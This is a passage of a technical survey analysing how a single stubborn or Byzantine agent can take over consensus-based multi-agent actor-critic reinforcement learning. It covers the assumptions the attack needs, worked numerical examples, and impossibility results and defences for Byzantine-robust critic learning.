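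$$\mathbb E\big[f(s,a)\,(r^j(s,a)-f(s,a)^\top\lambda_\theta^j)\big]=0,$$

$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(s)\,(r^j(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top v_\theta^j-\phi(s)^\top v_\theta^j)\big]=0 .$$

These equations are the same as those for the attack-free limit, except that the stubborn agent's private reward $r^j$ replaces the team-average reward $\bar r$. The honest agents' rewards no longer appear, however many honest agents there are. The stubborn agent may also have invented $r^j$, so it can choose what the other agents learn to value.

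The equations are linear in the reward, so subtracting the attack-free versions shows that the shift in every agent's critic, $v_\theta^j-v_\theta$, is the critic that would fit the reward $r^j-\bar r$. A stubborn agent whose reward equals the team average therefore does no harm, and doubling the difference between its reward and the average doubles the shift.

The proof first establishes that the parameters stay bounded, then looks at the stubborn agent on its own. Because this agent ignores all incoming messages, its critic learns as if it were the only learner in the environment. With shrinking step sizes, its noisy updates follow their average motion, which is the differential equation

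$$\dot v=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s)\,(r^j(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top v-\phi(s)^\top v)\big].$$

In an environment with one state, one constant feature and a reward of 1 per step, this becomes $\dot v=1-(1-\gamma)v$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the critic converges to 10, the discounted sum of these rewards.

With many states, the proof has to rule out critics that grow or oscillate forever. The paper does this by claiming that the transition matrix has only positive eigenvalues, which is not true in general. For example, a two-state environment that switches state with probability 0.9 has an eigenvalue of −0.8. The conclusion still holds, because averaging a value function over the possible next states cannot increase its mean square if each state is weighted by how often it occurs. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then makes the mean square strictly smaller, so the term that pulls $v$ back always dominates.

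The next step is to show that the honest agents follow the stubborn one. This step comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose convergence proof separates the agents' mean parameters from each agent's deviation from that mean. The first half of their proof shows that the deviations shrink to zero in proportion to the step size. It relies on the rows of the weight matrix summing to one, which keeps agents in agreement once they agree. The second half shows that the mean follows the team-average reward, which requires the columns to sum to one on average. Under the attack, the second half fails but the first still holds, so the agents still reach agreement and the stubborn agent's parameters spread to the others.

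Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta borrow the first half of Zhang and colleagues' argument, which requires each consensus step to reduce the expected squared disagreement, whatever values the agents hold. They state that a network that is connected on average meets this condition. A stubborn agent can break it, so borrowing the argument is slightly less safe than the paper suggests. For example, suppose eight agents form a line with Metropolis weights, and a stubborn agent at one end holds 1 while the other seven hold 0. The first consensus step moves the stubborn agent's neighbour to $1/3$, and the sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 0.875 to 0.889.

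The proof has this gap for sparse networks, but the result probably still holds for them. Sundaram and Gharesifard's argument allows disagreement to rise temporarily and requires only paths from the attacker, weights that stay above some minimum, and local steps that shrink to zero. It covers the line of eight agents as long as the parameters stay bounded. The original condition holds on a fully connected network with equal weights.

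The stubborn agent's parameters approach $\lambda_\theta^j$ and $v_\theta^j$. All agents' parameters approach one another, so the other agents' parameters approach the same values.

In the optimisation problem, an attacker could send a constant because it already knew its target answer. A stubborn agent in reinforcement learning has to learn what to send, because the critic that correctly values its chosen reward depends on every agent's current policy and changes as those policies improve. By continuing to learn, the stubborn agent keeps supplying the network with an up-to-date critic for its own objective.

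### What the honest actors then learn

An honest agent trains its actor on the temporal-difference error that it calculates from its reward model and critic. Once these have reached the stubborn agent's values, the error is

$$\Delta_t^i=f(s_t,a_t)^\top\lambda_\theta^j+\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})^\top v_\theta^j-\phi(s_t)^\top v_\theta^j .$$

This estimates how much better than expected the latest step was for agent $j$. As the algorithm prescribes, agent $i$ multiplies this estimate by the gradient of its own policy, and so learns which of its actions benefit $j$.

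For example, suppose an environment has one state and three agents: X, Y and a stubborn agent. Only X's choice between left and right affects the rewards.

| | X goes left | X goes right |
|---|---|---|
| X's reward | 4 | 0 |
| Y's reward | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn agent's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Team-average reward | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Going left is better for both X and the team. If X currently chooses each direction half the time, the attack-free models give left an advantage of $+0.5$ and right an advantage of $-0.5$. After the takeover, the models describe only the stubborn agent's reward, so left has an advantage of $-0.5$ and right has $+0.5$. X therefore learns to go right, which loses it 4 points and gains the stubborn agent 1.

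X's own reward can't correct this, because it affects the actor's update only through the local steps on the critic and reward model, and the consensus step removes their effect. X observes a reward of 4 for going left when its reward model predicts 0. But in an attack-free network the model would predict 1.33, which is also wrong for X. In this algorithm, an agent's private reward normally differs from the model's prediction, so a persistent error doesn't indicate an attack.

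The attacked network solves the same equations as a healthy network in which every agent's true reward is $r^j$. All $N$ agents, including the stubborn one, therefore cooperate to maximise $r^j$, and everything that makes the algorithm good at cooperation helps the attacker.

For the actors, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta reuse the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which guarantees only that the policies settle at a stable point of the average updates. That point can be a poor local optimum. Suppose the attacker invents a reward of 10 if two honest agents both press a button, −5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Each honest agent then does better by pressing only if the other presses with probability above $1/4$. Two agents that rarely press at first will therefore learn never to press, and the attacker will get 0 instead of 10.

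The stubborn agent also has to express its reward through features that the designers chose for the team's task. Suppose the only feature about one robot is its distance from its assigned target. An attacker that wants that robot in the top-left corner cannot encode this goal in $\lambda$ or $v$. At best, it can drive the robot towards or away from its target. The paper treats this limitation as approximation error, the gap between the best linear fit and the true reward or value. The paper suggests choosing better models to reduce the error, but they would also give an attacker finer control.

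The switch to discounted rewards adds another approximation. Zhang and colleagues proved their actor theorem for the long-run average reward per step. The gradient of a discounted sum gives extra weight to states that occur early, whereas the updates in the theorem weight states by how often they occur in the long run, so the two can point in different directions. The paper's conclusion that the network "locally maximizes the adversary's objective function" is therefore slightly stronger than its theorem supports, even if the models fit perfectly. The discounted algorithm involves the same approximation when there is no attacker, so it doesn't protect honest agents.

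### The grid experiment

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta tested the attack on the six-by-six grid task mentioned earlier. At every step, each of the five agents loses a point for every move between it and its target cell and for every agent it collides with. All the agents can communicate directly with one another, and each honest agent gives all five agents a weight of $1/5$. Actors, critics and reward models are neural networks with two hidden layers.

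The researchers trained the agents for 200 episodes, once with five honest agents and once with four honest agents and one stubborn attacker. Each episode began from random positions and ended when the agents had reached their targets or after 1,000 steps. Without the attacker, all five agents learned near-optimal policies and were on their targets in the final state shown in the paper. With the attacker, only the attacker reached its target. It quickly learned a near-optimal policy, while the other four agents performed poorly.

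The stubborn agent can redirect the group because its reward depends only on its own position and on whether anyone collides with it. Other agents' distances from their targets don't affect its reward, so it gains nothing when they arrive. It also gains nothing from ending the episode early, because it already receives the maximum reward of 0 per step while it sits undisturbed on its target. An honest agent that trains on the stubborn agent's critic and reward model can learn only to keep out of the stubborn agent's way, because those models contain no information about where the honest agent itself should go.

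An agent that chooses among its five actions at random spends equal time in all 36 cells. Before any collisions, it loses an average of 3 points per step if its target is one of the four central cells, and 5 if its target is in a corner. That adds up to roughly 3,000 to 5,000 points over a full episode, while a trained agent loses almost nothing after the first few steps. The attacked agents may not move at random, but their movements have little to do with their own targets, because the attacker in this test ignored those targets and needed the agents only to leave it space.

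The experiment is therefore good evidence that one stubborn agent can stop the others from learning the team's task, but much weaker evidence that they learn to serve the attacker. The stubborn agent can reach its target in this task without help, so it would probably have succeeded even if its messages had only confused the other agents. A better test would reward the attacker for something it cannot do alone, such as getting the other four agents into a corner. The theorem covers invented rewards of that kind, but the attacker in the experiment uses the ordinary reward function.

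Consistent with the proof, the estimates of the team's reward converged in both runs, though more slowly with the attacker. If the attack had only made learning unstable, they might not have converged at all.

The evidence comes from a single small task. The paper presents its results as curves and a picture of the final grid, without a table of returns or the number of training runs, so a reader can't judge how much the outcome varies between runs.

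The experiment also differs from the theorem in using neural networks, whereas the proof requires linear critics and reward models. Neither the attack nor the original algorithm has a convergence proof for neural networks. Much of the argument still holds, because the consensus step averages parameters in the same way for both kinds of model. If an agent's local steps stay bounded and their sizes shrink to zero, the averaging will still draw it to the stubborn agent's parameters. However, the proof no longer guarantees that the stubborn agent's own learning will settle on a useful critic. Training a single agent with a neural network carries the same risk, and in the grid task the attacker's training succeeded.

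## The assumptions the attack needs

The takeover theorem of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta makes seven numbered assumptions. The attack depends on some of them, and a network that violated one of those would escape the takeover or suffer some other damage. The rest are needed only for the proof, so violating them would not protect the network.

### Small learning steps

The theorem assumes that the step sizes shrink to zero. The following example, which is illustrative and not a published experiment, shows what happens if they don't. Five agents all communicate with one another, and each honest agent gives all five a weight of $1/5$. They estimate the average rewards of two actions, A and B, and update both estimates in every round with a constant step size $a$. The four honest agents receive a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, while the stubborn agent receives 0 for A and 1 for B. The true team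 averages are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the group should choose A.

Once the stubborn agent has learned its own reward $r_s$, it keeps sending that number. An honest agent with estimate $x$ and reward $r_h$ takes its local step and then averages:

$$x\leftarrow\tfrac45\big[(1-a)\,x+a\,r_h\big]+\tfrac15\,r_s,\qquad\text{which stops changing at}\qquad x=\frac{4a\,r_h+r_s}{1+4a}.$$

At a step size of $a=0.1$, the honest agents' estimates settle at $0.4/1.4=0.286$ for A and $1/1.4=0.714$ for B, so the group picks B. The two estimates are equal at $a=0.25$, and the group picks A at larger step sizes. The attacker fully controls the estimates only in the limit as $a$ goes to 0, but any $a$ below 0.25 makes the group choose wrongly. If all agents start from zero with $a=0.1$, the honest agents prefer A for six rounds, while the attacker is still learning its own reward, and switch to B in the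 seventh. With a shrinking step size of $t^{-0.6}$, they switch in the twelfth round and continue to prefer B.

With constant steps, the number of honest agents matters. In a fully connected network of $N$ agents, the decision flips at $a=1/(N-1)$, which is about 0.01 for a hundred agents. The order of operations also matters a little. In the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, agents average before they take the local step, which gives their own experience slightly more weight. The estimates at $a=0.1$ then become 0.357 and 0.643, and the decision flips at $a=1/6$ instead of $a=1/4$.

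The example makes learning easier for the honest agents than it usually is, because they learn about both actions in every round. Usually an agent learns only about the action it just took, while the consensus step averages the estimates for all actions. An action taken a fraction $p$ of the time then has an effective step size of $pa$. With $a=0.3$, the group in the example chooses correctly, but if each action is taken half the time, the estimate for B rises to 0.625 and the group chooses wrongly. Once the group favours B, it rarely tries A, so the honest agents' evidence about A weakens further.

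Critics are easier to capture than reward models, because a critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value, which already contains the attacker's influence. In an example with two states, each with a 0.9 probability of persisting to the next step, a discount factor of 0.9, and a critic with one entry per state, a local step removes on average only $0.14a$ of the error in the estimated difference between the states. At $a=0.3$, the attacker's share of that estimate is about 86 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the original example.

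*Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks* (Ying and Sayed, 2014) studies agents that minimise loss functions using noisy data, in networks where some groups send information to others but receive none back. The paper gives malicious intruders as one cause of such networks. It proves that if the step size is constant and small enough, every receiving agent ends up near a limit that the senders alone determine, with a mean-square error of the order of the step size.

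In an experiment, Figura, Lin and colleagues trained five agents with constant learning rates of 0.01 for the critic and reward model and 0.002 for the actor. With their defensive filter switched off, the honest agents still ended up serving the stubborn agent's objective. In the illustration, a step size of 0.01 gives the attacker a share of 96 per cent, although that step size is not directly comparable to a neural network's learning rate.

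Taking larger steps is a risky defence for honest agents, because large steps leave more random error in the estimates and can make learning unstable. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) reports instability when the policy's initial learning rate was 0.30. *Success and Failure of Adaptation-Diffusion Algorithms for Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks* (Morral, Bianchi and Fort, 2014) gives a subtler correction. If unbalanced weights give agent $i$ a share $v_i$ of the common objective, dividing its step size by $v_i$ restores the equal average. Under this attack every honest agent's share is zero, so the correction would need infinitely large steps.

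### A path from the attacker to everyone else

The attacker's parameters must reach an honest agent, either directly or through other agents. The attack doesn't need a path back to the attacker, because a stubborn agent ignores the parameters it receives. Two-way links to a stubborn agent therefore work as one-way links, and in a network whose links are already one-way, only paths leading away from the attacker matter.

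The links in the path can work at different times. Influence crosses each link when it is working and remains in the receiver's parameters until the next link comes up. Gaps of bounded length slow the takeover but do not prevent it.

On a sparse network, path length matters a great deal while steps are still large. Suppose the five agents of the illustration stand in a line, with the attacker at one end, and use Metropolis weights, which here are $1/3$ for each neighbour. The table shows the honest agents' final estimates of B's reward. Their estimates for A are one minus these, so an agent chooses B when its estimate for B is above 0.5.

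| Step size | All agents connected | Line: next to the attacker | Line: far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At a step size of 0.1, the attacker captures only its neighbour on the line, and the other three agents still choose A. At 0.01, it captures all four. Distance from the attacker therefore delays the attack and, with constant steps, sometimes protects agents from it, but agents whose steps shrink lose that protection later.

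The attacker's position also affects how quickly the attack works. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a study of networks of language-model agents, uses a similar averaging model for a star network, in which every outer agent talks only to a central hub. One stubborn agent eventually persuades all the others whether it is the hub or an outer agent, but it takes longer as an outer agent. With five agents and Metropolis weights, and ignoring local learning, the gap between the attacker and the other agents halves about every 3 rounds if the attacker is the hub and about every 16 if it is an outer agent.

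Honest agents that the attacker cannot reach keep their own estimates, so *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) analyses them as a separate network. They can also protect others. Suppose two of the four honest agents in the fully connected example listen only to each other, while the other two still listen to everyone. As the steps shrink to zero, the isolated pair settles on 1 for A and 0 for B. The other two, influenced by both that pair and the attacker, settle on $2/3$ for A and $1/3$ for B, so all four choose correctly. The isolated pair in effect acts as a second stubborn party, and its reward has more influence than intended.

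Link failures can have the same effect as the attack. If all of an honest agent's incoming links fail and it gives the unused weight to itself, it becomes a stubborn agent with a truthful reward, and the agents that receive its messages drift towards that reward. Ying and Sayed mention link failure as another way their one-way networks can arise. An edge attacker could cause this deliberately by deleting every message sent to one agent while letting that agent's own messages through.

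### Honest agents that keep giving it weight

The theorem requires every positive weight to stay above some fixed minimum. The attack needs less than that. If each honest agent in the fully connected example gives the attacker a weight $w$ and shares the rest among the honest agents, the attacker's share of the final estimate is

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)\,a}.$$

The attacker's influence depends on the size of $w$ relative to the step size $a$. If both shrink but $w$ shrinks more slowly, the attacker still takes over completely in the end. If they shrink in proportion, with $w=ca$, the attacker's share approaches $c/(c+1)$. It falls to zero only if $w$ shrinks faster than the step size. QD-learning, the tabular method described earlier, is open to the same attack because it is designed to shrink the weight on neighbours more slowly than the weight on new experience. To prevent the attack, honest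 agents that don't know who the attacker is would have to cut the weight they give to everybody, and they would then stop agreeing with one another.

Excluding the attacker works only if it leaves no path, direct or indirect, from the attacker to the honest agents. Suppose three of the four honest agents give the attacker no weight and average equally over the honest group, while the fourth still gives weight to all five agents. At $a=0.1$, the fourth agent's estimate for B is 0.45 and the others' is 0.31, so they all choose A. At $a=0.01$, the estimates are 0.87 and 0.83, so all four choose B even though only one of them takes parameters directly from the attacker.

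The attacker also doesn't have to ignore its neighbours completely. If it gives them a combined weight of $\varepsilon$ and keeps $1-\varepsilon$ for itself, its share of the common objective in the fully connected example with vanishing steps is $1/(1+5\varepsilon)$. An honest agent has $\varepsilon=0.8$ and a share of one fifth. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.05$ has a share of 80 per cent, and the group picks B whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. Assuming total refusal simplifies the theorem, but a test that detects only total refusal would miss an attacker that is nearly as effective.

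### One attacker or several

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta say that they assume a single attacker to simplify the analysis. With two stubborn agents in the fully connected example, whose rewards for some action are $p$ and $q$, the three remaining honest agents settle on

$$x=\frac{3a\,r_h+p+q}{2+3a},$$

which approaches $(p+q)/2$ as the steps vanish. The honest rewards disappear as before, and the group now serves the mean of the two attackers' rewards.

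Attackers with the same reward have the same effect as a single attacker, but faster, and honest agents then need a step size above $2/3$ to choose correctly. Attackers with different rewards interfere with each other. Suppose the first receives 0 for A and 1 for B, and the second receives 1 for A and 0.4 for B. The mean reward is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so the group picks B, although the second attacker prefers A. If the second attacker instead invents a reward of 2 for A, the mean for A rises to 1 and the group picks A. Rival attackers therefore have a reason to exaggerate their rewards, while a lone attacker gains nothing by multiplying its rewards, since the same action stays best.

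On sparse networks, several stubborn agents can prevent agreement. If the agents at the two ends of a line of five hold fixed values of 0 and 1, the three honest agents between them settle at $1/4$, $1/2$ and $3/4$. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that, in general, stubborn agents who disagree make consensus impossible, and that if they influence everyone, they alone determine the final opinions. Each honest agent then ends up with a mixture of the stubborn agents' values. An attacker's share of that mixture is the probability that a random walk starting at the honest agent, and moving from listener to source with probabilities equal to the weights, ends at that attacker.

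The same shares apply to critics and reward models, because the equations for both are linear in the reward. Each honest agent on the line would therefore train its actor on a different blend of the attackers' rewards. Because the honest agents would then have different goals rather than one shared wrong goal, they could keep adjusting to one another's policies without ever converging, and the theorem about actors does not cover that case.

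*An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) allows for several agents that skip the consensus rule and proposes a defence, but leaves the proof of convergence to later work.

### A shared set of features

The attacker needs the agents' shared features to steer the group, but it can do damage without them. Suppose the stubborn agent in the illustration lists the actions in the opposite order. It sends the pair (1, 0), meaning 1 for B and 0 for A, but the honest agents read it as 1 for A and 0 for B. They converge to the attacker's numbers just as before and happen to choose A. The attacker still determines the values the group converges to, but it no longer knows how the honest agents will interpret them.

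Only the messages have to be in the shared format, so an attacker could learn privately with a better model, fit the shared features to that model's outputs, and send the resulting parameters. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta suggest that gossip-based algorithms might remove the need for identical features, though they expect the convergence analysis to be hard.

### A reward that doesn't change

The theorem assumes that the attacker has a well-defined objective with bounded rewards. If the attacker kept changing its objective, the parameters would not converge, but the honest agents would still follow the objective as it changed.

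The honest agents' estimates also follow the attacker quickly. Their learning steps shrink during training but their averaging weights don't, so in the fully connected example each round closes a fifth of the gap to the attacker, even late in training. If the attacker swaps its two reported rewards every hundred rounds and the learning steps are tiny, the honest estimates swap almost completely each time. If it swaps them every round, each honest estimate alternates between $4/9$ and $5/9$, and the preferred action changes every round. The actors respond more slowly because their steps have shrunk, so an attacker that wants particular behaviour has to keep its reward steady long enough for the policies to move. An attacker that only wants to stop the group learning can change its reward as often as it likes.

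### The condition on disagreement

The proof's requirement that each consensus step reduce disagreement, which failed on the line of eight agents, is a condition on the matrix

$$\mathbb E\big[C_t^\top\big(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)C_t\big]$$

The spectral norm of the matrix must be below one. The paper's remark that connectivity is enough for this applies to balanced weights, which keep the mean unchanged, but the attack makes the weights unbalanced.

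For five fully connected agents with equal weights, the norm under attack is 0.64, so the condition holds on the network that Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta simulated. When agents are connected in a line, the condition can fail because the attacker's neighbour moves towards the attacker and pulls the mean away from the far end. Lin and colleagues point out that no quadratic measure of disagreement works for every sequence of row-stochastic weights, and use a different kind of comparison function. Morral and colleagues assume the contraction instead of deriving it from connectivity.

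The attack does not need this condition. A better quantity to follow is each honest agent's distance from the attacker. For the reward model, let $e_t^i=\lambda_t^i-\lambda_t^j$, where $j$ is the attacker. Because every row of weights sums to one, the algorithm gives

$$e_{t+1}^i=\sum_{k\ne j}c_t(i,k)\Big[e_t^k+\alpha_{v,t}\big(r_{t+1}^k-r_{t+1}^j-f_t^\top e_t^k\big)f_t\Big],\qquad f_t=f(s_t,a_t).$$

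The sum leaves out the weight that agent $i$ gives to the attacker. On a fixed network with a path from the attacker to everyone, this missing weight makes repeated averaging shrink the distances geometrically. Ying and Sayed proved the matrix version, that the block of weights receiving agents give one another has a spectral radius below one. On the line of five agents it is 0.96, so in the long run the distances fall by about 4 per cent per round. Differences in reward keep pushing the agents apart, but the decreasing step size $\alpha_{v,t}$ shrinks that push to zero. With bounded rewards and features, the distances therefore go to zero, and the same argument works for the critic. This argument fills the gap in the proof for fixed sparse networks. With a constant step size, the push does not shrink to zero, so some distance remains.

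The proof needs several other assumptions that the attack does not. Linearly independent features ensure that the equations have a single solution. If two features were identical, many parameter vectors would make the same predictions, and any of them would serve the attacker equally well. The attack also does not require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum.

The attack may not always need linearity, because Morral and colleagues' theorem allows non-convex costs. If the step sizes shrink to zero, the contraction condition holds and the parameters stay bounded, the theorem's weighted objective puts all its weight on a stubborn agent's cost. Training a neural network to fit rewards by reducing squared error is a problem of this form, at least if its samples are independent, but training a neural critic is not, because temporal-difference learning doesn't descend any fixed cost function.

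### What a real network would probably provide

Honest agents must already meet most of the attack's conditions in order to learn together. They share features, give weight to one another's parameters, and need communication paths that let every agent's experience reach all the others. A designer can't remove those paths without breaking the algorithm. The attack also needs the attacker's reward to stay stable, which the attacker controls. The presence of other honest agents in the group does not protect an honest agent.

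These are still the standard working assumptions. Lee and Panagou start from the same averaging rule and shared linear features, on networks whose two-way links change over time. One-way communication would not protect a real network from the attack either. Lin and colleagues call such communication inevitable among vehicles, drones and robots, because transmissions fail and some agents have more transmission power than others. In the later experiment by Figura, Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded on a network of five agents with one-way links.

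That experiment used constant step sizes, while *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* made the policy's learning rate shrink in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The attack can work with either choice as long as the critic's steps are small compared with the weight other agents give the attacker. The most likely exception is a large group with equal weights and constant steps, since each member then gives the attacker very little weight.

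The attacker and the honest algorithm both depend on full observation of states and actions, which is hard to arrange outside a simulation. Both published tests of the stubborn agent used simulated six-by-six grids, so they provide no direct evidence about the weights, step sizes or observations that a deployed network would have.

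## What no defence can guarantee

Honest agents can resist a takeover by combining the parameters they receive from others more carefully. But if any participant may be Byzantine, no rule for combining parameters can always recover the honest agents' exact average reward.

### Four reports and three possible averages

Suppose four agents report rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and at most one of them is Byzantine. The honest agents are trying to compute the average of the honest rewards only.

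| Byzantine agent | Honest rewards | Honest average |
|---|---|---|
| One that reported 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| One that reported 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

The reports are the same in all three cases, so a fixed rule gives the same answer each time and is wrong in at least two of them. An honest agent that reported 0 knows that it is honest, but it can't tell whether the other 0 is false, one of the 1s is false, or all the reports are true. More rounds of messages don't help, because a Byzantine agent can keep behaving exactly like an honest agent with the reward it reported.

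The safest answer is 1/2, which is off by at most 1/6. With 50 reports of 0, 50 reports of 1 and at most one Byzantine agent, the honest average lies between 49/99 and 50/99, so 1/2 is off by at most about 0.005. In the takeover, by contrast, one stubborn agent could impose any reward on a hundred others.

Even a small error can change what the agents should do. Suppose four agents report how much more each would earn from action A than from action B, and the reports are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The honest team should choose B if one of the agents reporting 1 is Byzantine, and A if one of the agents reporting −1 is. Because the reports are the same in both cases, no rule based on them can choose correctly in both.

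### The two impossibility theorems

Hairi and colleagues proved that agents learning a critic face the same problem. In their setting there are $N$ agents, at most $H$ of them are Byzantine, and $N\ge 3H+1$. Every agent can communicate directly with every other, and all of them follow the policy that the honest agents are evaluating. Give each agent $i$ in the set $\mathcal N^+$ of $N^+$ honest agents a weight $\alpha_i\ge0$, with the weights summing to one. The matching critic $v_\alpha$ is the solution of

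$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi(s)\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+}\alpha_i\,r^i(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top v_\alpha-\phi(s)^\top v_\alpha\Big)\Big]=0 .$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the attack-free case. A single learner would reach $v_\alpha$ if it received the weighted average of the honest rewards.

Ideally, every honest agent would converge to the critic that weights all honest agents' rewards equally, $\alpha_i=1/N^+$. The paper's first theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee this when $H>0$. To prove it, suppose agent $i$ always receives a reward of $i$. Agent 1 is Byzantine in one run and agent $N$ is Byzantine in another, but in both runs the Byzantine agent obeys every rule and learns from its true reward. Agents 2 to $N-1$ are honest in both runs and receive the same messages, so they must reach the same critic in both, even though the average honest reward is $(N+2)/2$ in the first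 run and $N/2$ in the second. With four agents, these averages are 3 and 2, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the correct values are 30 and 20. Any algorithm is therefore wrong by at least 5 in one of the runs.

The published proof has a small gap because it assumes that different constant rewards always produce different critics, which isn't true for every set of features. For example, if two states are equally frequent and the only feature equals 1 in one state and −1 in the other, every constant reward produces a critic of zero. Multiplying all the rewards by one of the features repairs the argument, so the theorem still holds.

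The weaker goal is to converge to $v_\alpha$ for some set of weights in which at least $\nu$ honest agents have a weight of at least $\xi>0$. The second theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee this for any $\nu$ above $N^+-H$, so up to $H$ honest agents may have no influence.

For example, suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and $H=1$. Any weighted average of the honest rewards is at most 2 if the agent with 4 is Byzantine, and at least 2 if the agent with 1 is Byzantine. The two agents that receive 2 can't tell these cases apart, so their answer has to be 2. But if the agent with 4 is Byzantine, a weighted average of the honest rewards 1, 2 and 2 equals 2 only if the honest agent with 1 has zero weight.

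Honest agents can lose their influence even when nobody attacks. Suppose four honest agents have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 2. Because the agent with 1 could be Byzantine, the group must settle on 2 instead of the true average of 1.75.

Both proofs adapt an argument from Part I of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015), in which each agent has a private cost function and the agents look for the single number that minimises the average cost. The paper also shows that, in this problem, algorithms can reach the limit of $N^+-H$ agents, each with a weight of at least $1/(2(N^+-H))$. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine and $H=3$, four of the seven honest agents are guaranteed a weight of at least 1/8 each. A lower-complexity algorithm guarantees only two honest agents a weight of at least 1/14.

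These guarantees are fairly loose. The four weights of 1/8 add up to only one half, so one honest agent could get 5/8 of the total weight and three could get none. But the result is still a mixture of the honest agents' objectives, which is much better than one the attacker invented.

### An algorithm that guarantees agreement

Hairi and colleagues offer an algorithm for the weaker goal. In each round, an honest agent discards the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest of the critic parameters and averages the rest. It then takes a local step based on its own reward. If the result falls outside a fixed range from $-R$ to $R$, the agent moves it to the nearest endpoint. The convergence theorem requires direct links between all agents, $N\ge3H+1$, step sizes that shrink to zero, and a critic with only one feature, which can only scale a fixed pattern of state values up or down.

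The theorem proves that the honest agents' parameters approach one another, but not that they approach a weighted average of the honest rewards. The paper acknowledges that the common value may never settle. Agreement alone is easy to achieve, since agents that always set their critics to zero agree perfectly. The fixed range doesn't add much accuracy. With rewards of at most 1, a feature that always equals 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives $R\approx63$, although the true value can't exceed 10.

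The researchers tested the algorithm on a navigation task with ten agents, two of them malicious. The theorem doesn't cover this test because the critic had 40 features and the step size was constant. Across three kinds of attack, the algorithm had the best overall results of the methods compared. Even under an attack designed to defeat trimming, its error was similar to that of plain averaging without attackers.

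The same test shows that agents can agree on the wrong answer. One rival method, Krum, has each agent adopt a single vector that lies close to many of the others. Under all three attacks, agents using Krum stayed in close agreement but had large errors.

### The cost of dimension

A critic with $d$ features is a vector of $d$ numbers, and agreeing on a vector is harder than agreeing on each number separately. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example with three honest agents and one Byzantine agent. The honest agents hold the vectors

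$$\big(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16\big),\qquad \big(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16\big),\qquad \big(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23\big).$$

If the agents agree on each coordinate separately, they may settle on $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$. Each coordinate is within the range of the honest values, but the vector isn't a weighted average of the honest vectors, because every such average sums to 1 and this vector sums to 1/2. For critics, this would mean learning state values that match no mixture of the honest agents' rewards.

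To rule this out, the agreed vector has to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Vaidya and Garg proved that, when all agents can communicate directly and in step with one another, exact agreement on such a vector is possible if and only if

$$N\ge\max\big(3H+1,\;(d+1)H+1\big).$$

A triangle shows where the dependence on $d$ comes from. Suppose three agents hold vectors at the corners of a triangle, and one of them may be Byzantine. If the agent at one corner is Byzantine, the answer must lie on the side joining the other two. The agents can't tell which agent is Byzantine, so the answer would have to lie on all three sides at once, and no point does. In $d$ dimensions, the same thing happens with $d+1$ agents at the corners of the $d$-dimensional equivalent of a triangle.

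The requirement is slightly higher for algorithms that repeatedly average vectors and in which each agent remembers only its current vector. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, proved that these algorithms need at least $(d+2)H+1$ agents, so at least $(d+1)H+1$ must be honest. The navigation test, with 40 features and two Byzantine agents, would have needed at least 85 agents but had ten. In the five-agent grid task, a critic with a separate entry for each of the 60 million states would need more than 60 million agents to withstand a single attacker.

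Figura, Lin and colleagues cite this requirement as a reason not to try to eliminate the effects of an attack entirely. Even an algorithm that meets the bound does not eliminate them, because the attacker can still move the answer within the convex hull. Defences that only keep each coordinate within the honest range need far fewer agents, but they allow the kind of mismatch in the example above.

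### Three grades of success

Since exact recovery is impossible in general, defences differ in how close to it they are guaranteed to get. Let $v_t^i$ be honest agent $i$'s critic at time $t$ and $v^*$ the critic it should learn. We take $v^*$ to be the critic for the honest agents' average reward if some agents may be Byzantine, or the limit the critic would reach without an attack if only links are corrupted.

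| Grade | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Bounded error | The distance between $v_t^i$ and $v^*$ stays below some finite number |
| Convergence near the limit | $v_t^i$ ends up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$ |
| Exact convergence | $v_t^i$ converges to $v^*$ |

A bounded error may mean very little, since restricting the parameters to a fixed range is enough to achieve it. A defence's error bound should also be compared with the error of an agent that ignores all messages. False messages can't affect such an agent, and its error comes only from the difference between its own reward and the team's. In the four-report example it would answer 0 or 1 and could be wrong by 2/3, whereas an answer of 1/2 is wrong by at most 1/6. If the defence's bound is larger than the error of an agent learning alone, the bound doesn't show that communication is worth the risk.

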